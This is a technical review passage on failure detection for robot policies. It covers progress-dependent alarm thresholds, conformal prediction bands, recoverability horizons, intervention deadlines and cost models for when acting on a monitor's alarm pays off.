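General-purpose value models, which judge tasks they have not trained on, respond poorly to failure and recovery. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Some recordings showed the robot making an error and then correcting it, trying and failing to correct it, or carrying on regardless. The value should fall after the error, rise during an attempted repair, and fall again if the repair fails. The model with the best overall result scored 81.4 for tracking progress but only 15.6 for failure and recovery, which was the highest failure-and-recovery score of any model tested without task-specific examples.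 In some recordings, the values climbed back up after a failed repair, which would reassure a supervisor just when the robot needed help. The benchmark lets each model keep its own scale, so it cannot test calibration.

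## How can a robot set its alarm threshold by how far the task has got?

A supervisor may want a different alarm threshold at each stage of a task, because the same estimate of success can mean different things early and late. A robot can't set the threshold by normalized progress while it is running, because that depends on the episode's final length, which it doesn't yet know. Zollo and Zemel therefore treat their curves as an offline diagnostic. They suggest that the robot could instead use elapsed steps or expected duration, or judge the task's phase from its camera images.

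### Clocks

The simplest substitute divides the elapsed steps by the time limit. Another divides them by the length of a typical success. Suppose the cup task has a limit of 300 steps and a typical success takes 150:

| Moment | Normalized progress | Steps ÷ time limit | Steps ÷ typical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 75 of a success that takes 150 steps | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Step 75 of a slow success that takes 250 steps | 30% | 25% | 50% |
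| Step 75 of a failure that runs to the limit | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Step 150 of the same failure | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Dividing by the time limit gives the right answer only for failures, and a typical success ends when this clock reads 50%. The other clock passes 100% in a slow success while the robot is still working. At step 75, each clock reads the same in all three episodes because neither depends on what the robot is doing.

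*Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) uses a more refined estimate based only on elapsed time as a baseline. It averages the progress the training videos had reached by each frame, leaving out videos that had already ended. With three videos of 100, 150 and 300 frames, the estimate at frame 90 is the average of 90%, 60% and 30%, which is 60%. At frame 160 only the longest video is left, so the estimate falls to 53% even if the robot has worked steadily throughout.

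The researchers trained networks to predict progress from video, using about 300 demonstrations of six tasks. The networks were more accurate than both this clock and a constant guess of 50%. However, networks trained on full videos often made very large errors late in the action.

A supervisor can set an alarm threshold without knowing exactly what percentage of the task is complete. The threshold for step 75 can be based on past episodes at step 75, as long as the robot counts steps the same way each time. But a step count groups together episodes at different stages. At step 75 one robot may be lowering the cup while another is still reaching for the handle, so the threshold has to be loose enough for both.

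### Recognizing the stage

A monitor that recognizes the current stage can avoid this mixing. The user of *Grana* (2026) supplies a list of subtasks, and the model picks the unfinished one and estimates how far it has got. If the robot has completed k of K subtasks and a fraction p of the next one, its progress is

(k + p) / K

A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks is 6.5 / 9, or 72%, of the way through the task. If it drops the object and has to restart that subtask, its progress falls to 6 / 9, or 67%.

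The formula counts every subtask equally, however long it takes, and assumes that earlier subtasks stay complete after a mistake. The model can also misidentify the current subtask. If it mistook the seventh for the third, its progress estimate would be 2.5 / 9, or 28%, and the monitor would apply the threshold for the wrong stage.

*Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (2026) adds a small network to a VLA to estimate progress within a subtask. The network is trained to predict the fraction of the subtask's time that has passed, so within each subtask it has the same weaknesses as measuring progress by elapsed time.

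*ProgressVLA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress without a list of subtasks. Its network takes the instruction, the first image and the current image, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In training, the label for step t of a demonstration with T steps is t / T. The average error was 0.07 on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of long tasks.

They also tested the network on demonstrations from a physical robot, with and without earlier training on a large collection of robot recordings. The last two columns show how often the estimate rose above 0.9 in the final ten steps, as it should when a task is nearly finished.

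| Scene | Error, without earlier training | Error, with earlier training | Above 0.9 at the end, without | Above 0.9 at the end, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.10 | 54% | 82% |
| Desk lamp added | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4% | 81% |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.15 | 0.11 | 38% | 81% |

With an error of 0.10, a robot that is halfway through a task might appear to be 40% or 60% done. That is probably accurate enough to find the middle of the task, where OpenVLA's token confidence is most reliable. But the data were expert demonstrations that advanced steadily to success. The labels mark where each image falls in a demonstration, so they don't train the network to judge progress after a failure, such as a dropped cup.

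Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, trained a progress estimator whose estimates can fall as well as rise. They collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked each stage and each mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The target value rises steadily within a stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again.

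The network outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress, because similar scenes can occur at different stages. If an image could show the task at either 20% or 80%, averaging would give 50%, which is wrong in both cases. The method instead uses the probability peak closest to its previous estimate.

The average error was 0.011 on the parcel task and 0.033 on the bottle task. SARM, an earlier estimator that the researchers trained on the same targets, had average errors of 0.018 and 0.035. The bottle task is the better test of how the estimator handles mistakes, because 25 of its 120 test recordings contain one, compared with 1 of the 196 parcel recordings. The error on the bottle task rose to 0.060 when the researchers used the median of the predicted distribution instead of following a peak.

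But every recording ends in success, even those with mistakes, so the results don't show how the estimator behaves when a robot never recovers. The estimator also needs stage labels for each new task, and Wang and colleagues tested it on only one robot.

### The wine bottle

Zollo and Zemel demonstrate a threshold that varies with progress on a task from the Goal suite, in which OpenVLA has to put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule halts the robot when two conditions hold:

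- Token confidence is below the 10% quantile for that stage, meaning that it is among the lowest tenth of values across the task's episodes at the same percentage of completion.
- The gripper is within a few inches of an object or already touching one.

The second condition lets the robot gather more information while there is nothing nearby to knock over.

Confidence starts below the threshold in episodes 46 and 49, but the rule lets both continue because the gripper is not yet near an object. In episode 46, where the robot knocks the bottle over, confidence rises, then drops sharply between 20% and 40% completion. The rule could have halted the robot at 40%, before it touched the bottle, and passed the task to a person.

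In episode 49, which succeeded, the robot's confidence stays above the threshold after the start. Its confidence is low near the end, so a constant threshold could have stopped it just before it finished.

The rule fails in episode 1, where confidence drops below the threshold during the grasp but the robot goes on to succeed. In episode 29, confidence also dips during the grasp, falling slightly below the threshold at 20% completion as the robot tries to grip the rounded bottle. Confidence recovers as the robot carries the bottle towards the rack, then drops again when the robot starts to set it down, and the robot fails to place the bottle securely. Zollo and Zemel suggest that an awkward grip may have made the placement harder. The rule can't distinguish the two dips, although stopping at the grasp would have been right only in episode 29.

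Zollo and Zemel describe the demonstration as a proof of concept. They judged the gripper's distance from objects by eye and relied on normalized progress. They also calculated the thresholds from the same episodes they used to illustrate the rule.

The 10% in this rule is the share of all episodes, successes and failures together, that fall below the threshold at one stage, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The paper's plots show six stages, which gives each episode six chances to fall below a threshold. If low confidence at each stage were independent of the others, 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of episodes would fall below at least once. The true share is probably smaller because some episodes have low confidence throughout. The distance condition would also prevent some of the alarms.

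### A band built from successful episodes

To limit false alarms over a whole episode, a monitor has to set the thresholds for all the steps together. *SAFE* does this with functional conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses past data to set thresholds that keep false alarms under a chosen rate, provided new episodes resemble the old ones. The functional version sets thresholds for a whole curve, here the failure score from the first step to the last.

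The standard procedure starts with a set of successful episodes. At each step t, it calculates the average failure score μ_t and a width w_t that reflects how much the scores of ordinary successes vary at that step. It then takes a second set of n successful episodes and finds how far each one rose above the average at its worst moment, measured in widths:

e = maximum over t of (s_t − μ_t) / w_t

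Here s_t is the episode's failure score at step t. Finally, the procedure sorts the n values of e from smallest to largest. For a target false-alarm rate α, it picks the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and calls it q. The monitor raises an alarm whenever

s_t > μ_t + q × w_t

Suppose there are 19 episodes in the second set and the target is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest value. If q is 2.5, the thresholds might look like this:

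| Step | Average score in successes | Width | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.5 would raise an alarm at step 50 but would be normal at step 100.

The guarantee comes from ranking episodes by e. If a new successful episode resembles the 19 old ones, its e is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being no higher than q. Because e records the episode's worst moment, an episode with e no higher than q never crosses the threshold. The 10% therefore limits the share of successful episodes with any false alarm, however many steps they last.

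This limit holds on average over the sets of episodes that a supervisor might collect. With only 19 episodes, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 4% for one set and 16% for another.

The guarantee does not cover failures, because the procedure uses only successful episodes. If all episodes were equally long, a score unrelated to the robot would also meet the 10% target but would catch only about one failure in ten.

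*SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with a "nominal confidence" of 1 − α. Here α is the target rate of false alarms among successful episodes, but 1 − α is easy to misread as the probability that the robot will fail. If a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes, α is 10% and the detector catches half of the failures, the supervisor could receive 90 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so only about 36% of the alarms would be right.

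The guarantee also holds only if the new episode resembles the old ones, so the false-alarm rate can exceed the target on new kinds of task.

### How early SAFE raises an alarm

A stricter false-alarm target raises the thresholds, so the detector misses more failures and catches the others later. *SAFE* measures this trade-off by varying α and plotting balanced accuracy against average detection time on unseen tasks. Detection time is the point of the first alarm as a fraction of the episode, and a missed failure counts as 1.

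SAFE's two detectors had the best trade-off for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for a version of π0 on SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the scenes in real robot recordings. They did about as well as the best alternative for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10.

The researchers also asked people to watch videos of the failed episodes and mark when they would have taken over. With α at 15%, SAFE-MLP could raise alarms before that moment for both π0 and π0-FAST. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

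An alarm after one step must come from the starting scene or the instruction, because the robot has barely moved and can't have made a mistake yet. The detector may have learned which situations the robot usually fails in. Knowing this is useful to a supervisor, but it doesn't require watching the robot.

The times at which human annotators marked failures also make some alarms look earlier than they were. When a robot froze, the annotators marked the failure a few seconds later, and when it kept missing a grasp, they waited for a few attempts. If a promising attempt ran out of time, they marked the end of the episode. An alarm can therefore come before the marked failure time but after the first sign of trouble.

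### One threshold for the whole episode

Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for each of their two signals, feature distance and plan disagreement. They argue that a threshold that changes with time doesn't suit episodes of very different lengths, such as those in their drawer task. Only a few slow successes would reach the late steps, leaving little data for setting the threshold there, and no data past the longest success. The same step could also fall at different stages of the task in different episodes.

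A constant threshold has to be higher than the scores that successful runs normally reach at any stage. In the example above, it would have to be about 0.65 to allow for normal scores at step 100, so it would miss a suspicious score of 0.5 at step 50.

Which kind of threshold works better also depends on the score. SAFE-MLP's running total never falls, so a slow success could eventually cross any constant threshold low enough to be useful. A band avoids this by comparing the total with the totals of past successes at the same step. Huang and colleagues' VLAConf adjusts for time within the score itself, by giving its network the step number. Seligmann and colleagues' signals don't accumulate, which makes a constant threshold more reasonable.

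They also set their thresholds by conformal prediction, with a 5% target for false alarms and only 20 successful episodes per real-world task. With so few episodes, the standard rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores (21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20), so a single unusual success can push it too high. On a task with blocks, using π0.5, feature distance caught only 3% of failures at its threshold, although its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73. Plan disagreement caught 82%.

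Either signal can trigger the alarm, so a 5% false-alarm target for each allows a combined rate of up to 10%. On the drawer task with π0.5, the combined detector raised alarms in 33% of successful episodes. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their method gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

### Measuring accuracy and speed together

Results at a single threshold depend heavily on how the researchers chose it. Seligmann and colleagues therefore propose a metric that covers all thresholds, the area under the penalized detection time curve (AUCPDT). It combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with detection speed.

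For a failed episode, the penalized detection time is the fraction of the episode that has passed when the first alarm sounds, or 1 if there is no alarm. If a detector catches 30 of 40 failures, on average a fifth of the way through the episode, and misses the other 10, its average penalized time is (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 1) / 40 = 0.4. Without the penalty, a detector could look fast by catching only the most obvious failures.

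The calculation considers every possible threshold and discards any that another threshold beats on both precision and time. It then sorts the rest by precision P and adds up the penalized times (PDT), weighting each by the gain in precision over the previous threshold:

AUCPDT = Σ (P_k − P_{k−1}) × PDT_k

Lower values are better. The sum starts at the task's failure rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every episode already has that precision. Suppose a robot fails in 40% of episodes and its detector has these thresholds:

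| Threshold | Precision | Average penalized time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the start of every episode | 0.40 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| No alarms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AUCPDT is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.24. The metric counts a detector that never raises an alarm as having a precision of 1. The worst possible score here is 0.60, which is one minus the failure rate. For a robot that fails in 90% of episodes, the worst score is 0.10, so the metric can compare detectors on the same task and robot, but not across tasks with different failure rates.

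AUCPDT can distinguish detectors that have similar accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues compared their combined detector with STAC, which samples many plans at each step and checks whether successive sets agree. On LIBERO-plus with X-VLA, STAC's average area under the precision-recall curve rounded to 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the combined detector. But STAC's AUCPDT was worse, at 0.31 compared with 0.18, because its alarms came later.

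AUCPDT also doesn't require people to mark when each failure began, a partly arbitrary judgment when a robot can retry a missed grasp. But it measures only how early an alarm comes as a fraction of the episode, so an alarm 20% of the way through gets the same score whether the cup is still on the table or already broken.

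## How late can help arrive, and when does acting on an alarm pay?

An alarm is useful only if a helper can still rescue the attempt when it sounds and the benefit of the rescues outweighs the losses from false alarms. Detection scores such as the AUROC measure neither condition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both in *RESCUE* by returning a simulated robot to earlier moments of an episode and trying different responses from each one.

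### Replaying the same moment

If a person takes over from a physical robot and the task succeeds, nobody can tell whether the robot would have succeeded alone. A simulator avoids this problem because it can save the complete state of the scene and the policy and restore it as often as needed, so researchers can run the task from the same point with and without the takeover.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for their 1,562 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They saved the state each time the robot planned a new chunk of movements, which was every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5. They restarted from 10,083 of these saved states, several times each, for 128,340 restarts in all. A little random noise in the arm's movements made the restarts differ.

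In each restart, the VLA either continued immediately or resumed after the robot ran a fixed recovery script. In the script, the arm first freezes for 8 steps. If the gripper is closed, the arm then lowers it for 6 steps and opens it for 4. Finally, the arm pulls back for 8 steps and waits for 4 more. The script doesn't use the camera, so it doesn't adapt to what went wrong. It takes 20 steps, or 30 if the gripper is closed, and the episode still ends at step 220.

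The method depends on the restarts being faithful to the original. In 3,000 test replays, the arm followed its recorded path exactly.

### The recoverability horizon

The recoverability horizon is the latest point in an episode at which the available help still has a set chance of rescuing the task. Let V(s_t) be the chance of success within the remaining time, starting from the state at step t and using the best available response. For a required chance τ, the horizon is

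H = max { t : V(s_t) ≥ τ }

If V never reaches τ, the episode has no horizon. Most of the results use τ = 0.5. In one failed episode, the robot still had an even chance at step 48 but not at step 56.

The estimates of V are deliberately cautious, because a few lucky restarts could make a hopeless state look recoverable. Each state starts with four restarts, and states near the 50% mark get 16. The rule then takes a low estimate of the success rate, so two successes out of four do not count as an even chance, and a state with 16 restarts needs ten successes to reach that mark.

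Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on LIBERO-plus, only 14 contained any recoverable state if the robot continued, compared with 34 if the recovery script was also available. The table counts the failures with at least one recoverable state under each response. The last two rows come from LIBERO-Spatial episodes in which the researchers weakened the robot by adding noise to its movements.

| Robot and tasks | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
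|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In 52 of the 66 failures in the top row, the robot's chance of succeeding on its own was below 50% at every saved state. The robot was probably facing a variant of the task that it could rarely do, so a supervisor would have gained little by waiting for signs of trouble.

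For the 14 failures that continuing could have rescued, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. In episodes where these events occurred, the horizon typically came 7 steps after the robot's first grasp attempt and 34 steps before it dropped an object. The attempt was therefore usually lost before anything looked obviously wrong.

The script moved the median horizon to step 64. In the 13 failures that had a horizon under both responses, the horizon came a median of 40 steps later with the script, although it came earlier in two. Opening the gripper and backing away probably helps a robot that keeps repeating the same mistake. When the researchers removed the added noise from the restarts, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures they could replay this way, while the script could rescue 31.

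But the script made things worse for the weakened robot. It abandons good grasps as well as bad ones and uses up time. For π0.5, it rescued no more failures than continuing did, and the median horizon was earlier, at step 70 instead of step 90.

The point at which help comes too late also depends on the time limit. In a side test with π0.5, the researchers gave each restart a new time limit equal to the length of a typical success. The horizon moved 30 steps later in the 27 failures that had one under both limits, and 29 of the 55 failures changed between recoverable and unrecoverable. They ran this test before fixing an error in how the restarts reproduced sensor noise, so it shows only that the time limit matters a lot. A person who takes over a real robot may have no such limit.

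### Recoverability can rise again

The chance of rescue can fall and then rise again as a failure unfolds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested 20 of the OpenVLA-OFT failures, using 32 restarts at every saved state. With the recovery script, the chance of rescue clearly fell and then rose in 8 of the 20. When the robot just continued, this happened in none.

A script that lets go of the object could produce this pattern if it fails while the hand is over the edge of a shelf but works a few steps later, when the hand is over the table. So a horizon at step 64 does not mean help would have worked at every earlier step. A supervisor about to use a fixed recovery routine may do better to wait briefly, though waiting too long loses the task.

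### Do alarms come in time?

Among failures that had both an alarm and a horizon for continuing, every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the episodes. The stall monitor, which times how long the robot's hand has stayed still, raised its alarms in OpenVLA-OFT's failures at step 133 on average, long after the median horizons of 44 and 64.

A fair test of a monitor's timing compares it with random alarms on the same episodes, because late alarms alone don't show that its timing is bad. The horizon comes so early that an alarm at a random step would also be late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. The timing of a detector modelled on *SAFE* was within the range expected from random alarms.

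The horizon for continuing is the point after which the robot will probably fail alone. A person might still rescue the task much later, so an alarm after that point can be worth having if the helper is better than the robot.

*ValueFormer* (2026) measured warning time against real human takeovers of a sandwich-making robot. A monitor trained on hand-labelled mistakes raised its alarm a median of 1.2 seconds before the operator took control. After further training on records of earlier takeovers, the median was 2.4 seconds, and the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%. Both versions wrongly flagged 5% of video frames, which could mean false alarms in many more than 5% of episodes. The results show that the monitor can anticipate when this operator would step in, but the operator may have stepped in well before or after the last moment when a takeover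 could still help.

### An emergency stop that comes too late

The deadline is easiest to define when the only help is an emergency stop. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. Only friction holds the object in place, so a sharp turn can throw it off. A stop also jolts the tray, and after a certain point the object falls whether the robot stops or not.

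The researchers find this latest intervention time by binary search. Suppose the object falls at step 80. They replay the run and stop the robot at step 40. If the object stays on the tray, they try stopping at step 60. If it falls this time, they try step 50. They continue until stopping at one step saves the object and stopping at the next doesn't.

This takes far fewer replays than testing every step, but it assumes that once stopping fails at one step, it fails at every later step. That assumption was false for the recovery script in *RESCUE* in 8 of 20 episodes. It could also be false for a tray that repeatedly changes direction, where stopping might be dangerous during a turn and safe again afterwards.

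The researchers collected 5,775 simulated runs and 254 real ones. For the real failures, they found the latest intervention time by repeating the run and physically stopping the robot at different times. They then trained a network to track the object's motion relative to the tray from two cameras and the robot's joint readings. The network outputs a risk value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the latest intervention time and 1 when the object falls, so a risk of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of failure.

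Their scoring treats an alarm after the deadline as a false alarm, even if the object does fall. For failures caught in time, they also report a timeliness ratio, the alarm time divided by the deadline time. A ratio of 1 means the alarm came at the last useful moment.

| Detector and data | Precision | Recall | Timeliness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFAIL, simulated runs | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.923 |
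| PREFAIL, real runs | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.932 |
| Fail-Detect variants, simulated runs | 0.369–0.389 | 1.000 | 0.082–0.267 |
| Fail-Detect variants, real runs | 0.478–0.507 | 1.000 | 0.195–0.303 |

Fail-Detect, an earlier method, looks for situations unlike those in the successful training runs. On these fast movements it raised an alarm in every run, so its perfect recall was no help in telling failures from successes.

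The high timeliness ratio suits a machine better than a person. In one real run, the object would have fallen after about 0.86 seconds, so an alarm 93% of the way to the deadline would leave about 0.06 seconds to react. Instead, the arm slowed automatically based on the risk value and finished in 1.3 seconds, compared with a planned 1.2 seconds at full speed and at least 1.8 seconds if it had moved slowly from the start.

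The results cover one kind of task with one object on the tray, and the test runs came from the same collection as the training runs. Finding the deadline on other physical tasks would be slow, because each candidate moment needs its own replay and reset.

### When no repair works any more

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a deadline for household robots that both drive and manipulate objects. The robot plans 50 movements at a time, about five seconds of work, and normally doesn't look at the scene again until it has finished them. If a cup slips early in those five seconds, the arm carries on as if it were still holding it.

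A separate network predicts what the cameras should see as the planned movements take effect. If the actual images differ from the prediction for long enough, a monitor raises an alarm and the VLA rewrites the rest of its plan. The irreversibility time is the earliest moment after which none of the tested rewriting methods can restore success. This deadline is looser than the one in *RESCUE*, which requires an even chance of rescue.

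The researchers disturbed 1,080 simulated episodes of 12 tasks, for example by pushing or moving an object. They count an alarm as timely if it comes after the disturbance and a new plan can start before the irreversibility time. The VLA needs about 0.3 seconds, or three control steps, to produce the new plan, while the robot keeps following the old one.

The monitor raised timely alarms in 77.9% of the disturbed episodes that would otherwise have failed, and false alarms in 4.8% of ordinary successes. The typical timely alarm left 13.2 steps, or 1.3 seconds, to spare after the 0.3-second delay. A version that predicted the images without the planned movements as input raised timely alarms in only 48.6% of the same disturbed episodes. Including the planned movements helps a monitor distinguish a slipping cup from one the robot is moving deliberately.

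The researchers also varied the delay between the alarm and the new plan, starting from the same saved state each time.

| Delay | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| 0.1 seconds | 53.2% |
| 0.3 seconds | 47.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 42.0% |
| 1 second | 31.4% |

When the robot ignored the alarm and waited for its next scheduled plan, it succeeded in 34.0% of episodes, so a one-second delay eliminated the alarm's entire benefit. A person would usually need more than a second to notice an alarm and take the controls, but could also attempt repairs that the VLA can't.

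Stronger disturbances were easier to detect but harder to recover from. The rate of timely alarms rose from 71.2% for light disturbances to 82.0% for heavy ones, while the share of recoverable episodes fell from 90.4% to 42.1%. A monitor's detection rate can therefore be highest for the failures where its alarms are least useful.

For failures without any deliberate disturbance, two annotators who couldn't see the monitor's output marked the last moment they thought the robot could recover. The monitor was timely in 70.4% of these 186 failures. When other annotators' judgments aren't available, the time when a set of repairs stops working is the more repeatable standard, but it depends on which repairs are in the set.

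Liu and colleagues also had annotators sort 140 failures that still occurred after a disturbance with the whole system running. Missed or late alarms accounted for 31.4%, and in another 23.6% the task had become physically impossible to rescue before the new plan could start. In 14.3% the VLA misunderstood the task or chose the wrong movement, which a correct alarm could not have fixed. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

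### What a false alarm may cost

Interrupting the robot can be a bad choice even when the alarm is timely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worth stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting again. They measure every penalty in resets, and assume that the time taken by a typical successful episode counts as 0.1 resets. OpenVLA-OFT's median successful episode on LIBERO-plus took 97 steps, so each step counts as 0.1 / 97, or about 0.00103 resets.

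In this model, stopping a failing attempt early saves very little. The attempt needs a reset either way, so an alarm saves only the steps left before step 220, when the attempt would have ended. An alarm at step 133 saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets.

A false alarm adds one reset, plus a fresh start equivalent to about 0.30 resets on average, including possible further failures. It saves the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken, about 0.06 resets. The net loss is 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times what a correct alarm saves.

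The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate at which these costs and savings cancel:

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (1 + c × (t_fa − T_s) + C)

The values for OpenVLA-OFT with the stall monitor are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of episodes that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
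| t_d | Average alarm time in failures | 133.0 steps |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | 61.9 steps |
| T_s | Average natural length of the successes it interrupts | 116.0 steps |
| C | Expected cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 |

The saving per failure is 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 = 0.0788, and the cost per false alarm is 1 − 0.0558 + 0.2972 = 1.2414. Since p / (1 − p) is 0.159, the break-even rate is

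f* = 0.159 × 0.0788 / 1.2414 = 0.0101

The monitor can therefore afford to interrupt about 1.01% of the episodes that would have succeeded. It actually interrupted 7.25%.

In 1,000 attempts, 137 would fail. The monitor catches about 121 of them, which saves roughly 11 resets' worth of time. It also interrupts about 63 of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, which loses roughly 78 resets' worth. The net loss is 67 resets over the 800 or so attempts that still succeed, which matches the researchers' direct calculation of 0.0835 extra resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14).

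To break even, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have to keep its false-alarm rate below 2.78% to 3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02% to 2.39% for π0.5. For π0.5 with the stall monitor, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Researchers often set thresholds to target a 5% false-alarm rate, which is too high for this response even when the monitor meets it.

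### How much depends on the assumed costs

These costs are assumptions, not measurements from a working robot. Changing the cost assigned to time made little difference to the conclusion. The stall monitor's benefit was equivalent to 0.0870 resets per task when the time for a typical success was counted as 0.05 resets, and 0.0551 when it was counted as 0.5.

The model doesn't account for damage, and the simulated robots failed only by running out of time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to D resets, and the monitor always stopped the robot before the damage happened, the stall monitor would break even at a D of about 0.6 with the same inputs. Damage from a robot that handles glass could easily exceed that, although alarms at step 133 might often come too late to save the glass.

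The model also leaves out a human helper, who could look at the robot after an alarm and leave a healthy attempt alone. Suppose each look is equivalent to 0.02 resets, or about 20 steps, and the person always judges correctly whether to reset. The same monitor would then be worth using even with false alarms in nearly half of the successful episodes. If each look were equivalent to 0.1 resets, the monitor would not be worth using even with no false alarms, because a correct alarm saves only 0.09 resets. The 1.01% figure is therefore a limit for automatic resets and is little guide to how many alarms a supervisor should accept.

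### Monitors compared with doing nothing

The table shows how much extra effort, measured in resets, each completed LIBERO-plus task takes when the robot is stopped and reset at each alarm. A positive number means that never intervening takes less effort. The stall monitor's figure for π0.5 was calculated from the published inputs, and the researchers reported the others.

| Reason for stopping | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
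|---|---|---|
| The hand has stalled | +0.084 | +0.085 |
| The movements are jerky | +0.056 | +0.070 |
| A SAFE-style detector raises an alarm | +0.499 | – |
| Several sampled movements disagree | – | +0.024 |
| The episode has reached step 168 | +0.004 | – |

The last rule ignores the robot. It did better than any monitor tested on OpenVLA-OFT, but its cost was statistically indistinguishable from that of never intervening.

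The SAFE-style detector did worst even though it ranked failures well. Its threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on the validation data, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out tasks. A conformal guarantee would not have covered those tasks either. The disagreement monitor raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successes, few enough that an otherwise perfect detector would still have been worth acting on. But it caught too few failures, too late, to make up for the false alarms.

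Running the recovery script at each alarm, instead of resetting, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no monitor had a reliably lower cost than doing nothing on LIBERO-plus. Choosing each threshold to minimize cost led to thresholds that never raised an alarm on the test episodes for five of the eight combinations of monitor and response.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five standard measures of detection and timing, including AUROC and AUCPDT, favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 cases. The cost comparison with never intervening did not favour it in any. Episode length inflated some of the detection scores, but the cost results show that even accurate scores would not be enough to decide whether to act on an alarm.

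Acting on alarms is more worthwhile when the robot fails more often, because there are more failures to offset each false alarm. The factor p / (1 − p) rises from 0.16 for a robot that fails in 14% of episodes to 0.52 for one that fails in 34%. In the weakened conditions, the SAFE-style detector did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest gain was 0.0431 resets per task, for the robot that failed 34% of the time. But a high failure rate isn't enough by itself. When the robot failed in 58% of episodes, the stall monitor's 9.68% false-alarm rate was about the highest an otherwise perfect detector could have without doing worse than never intervening. The monitor added 0.26 resets per task because it raised its alarms late and missed some failures.

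### Rescues and disruptions

Resetting always abandons the current attempt, whereas a repair may save it or spoil it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simpler rule for this case, which they tested on language-model agents. Let p be the failure rate without help, r the share of failures that the intervention rescues and h the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

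p × r − (1 − p) × h

which is positive when p > h / (r + h).

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated set of household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. At those rates, it could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The pilot's agent failed about 89% of the time, and its success rate rose slightly. On a question-answering benchmark, where agents failed much less often, the same kind of intervention cut one agent's success rate by more than 25 points, even though the model that predicted the failures had an AUROC of 0.94.

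The rule also explains why the repairs in *CheckVLA* raised the success rate. On episodes without deliberate disturbances, they rescued 21.6% of failures and ruined 2.7% of successes, so the break-even failure rate is 0.027 / (0.216 + 0.027), or 11%. Without repairs, the robot failed in 38.6% of these episodes. The rule predicts a gain of 6.7 points, and the measured success rate rose by 7.5 points, from 61.4% to 68.9%. A robot that failed in only 14% of episodes would gain less than one point from the same repairs. The rule doesn't account for the helper's time.

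It also uses averages, but a supervisor has to decide about a single episode. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted language-model agents from the same point in a task, much as *RESCUE* does with robots, and compared continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up. In the ALFWorld situations where a trained failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%, and the score did not distinguish the two groups.

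Training the monitor on how much an intervention would achieve improved its decisions. With the same inputs and the same type of model, this training cut the average loss from choosing the wrong action from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a failed attempt counts as a loss of about 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the helper, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions called the helper in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%, while one that relied on the risk of failure called it in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it were no better, because the rescaling left the ranking of situations unchanged.

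## Should the robot ask for help now or wait for a better estimate?

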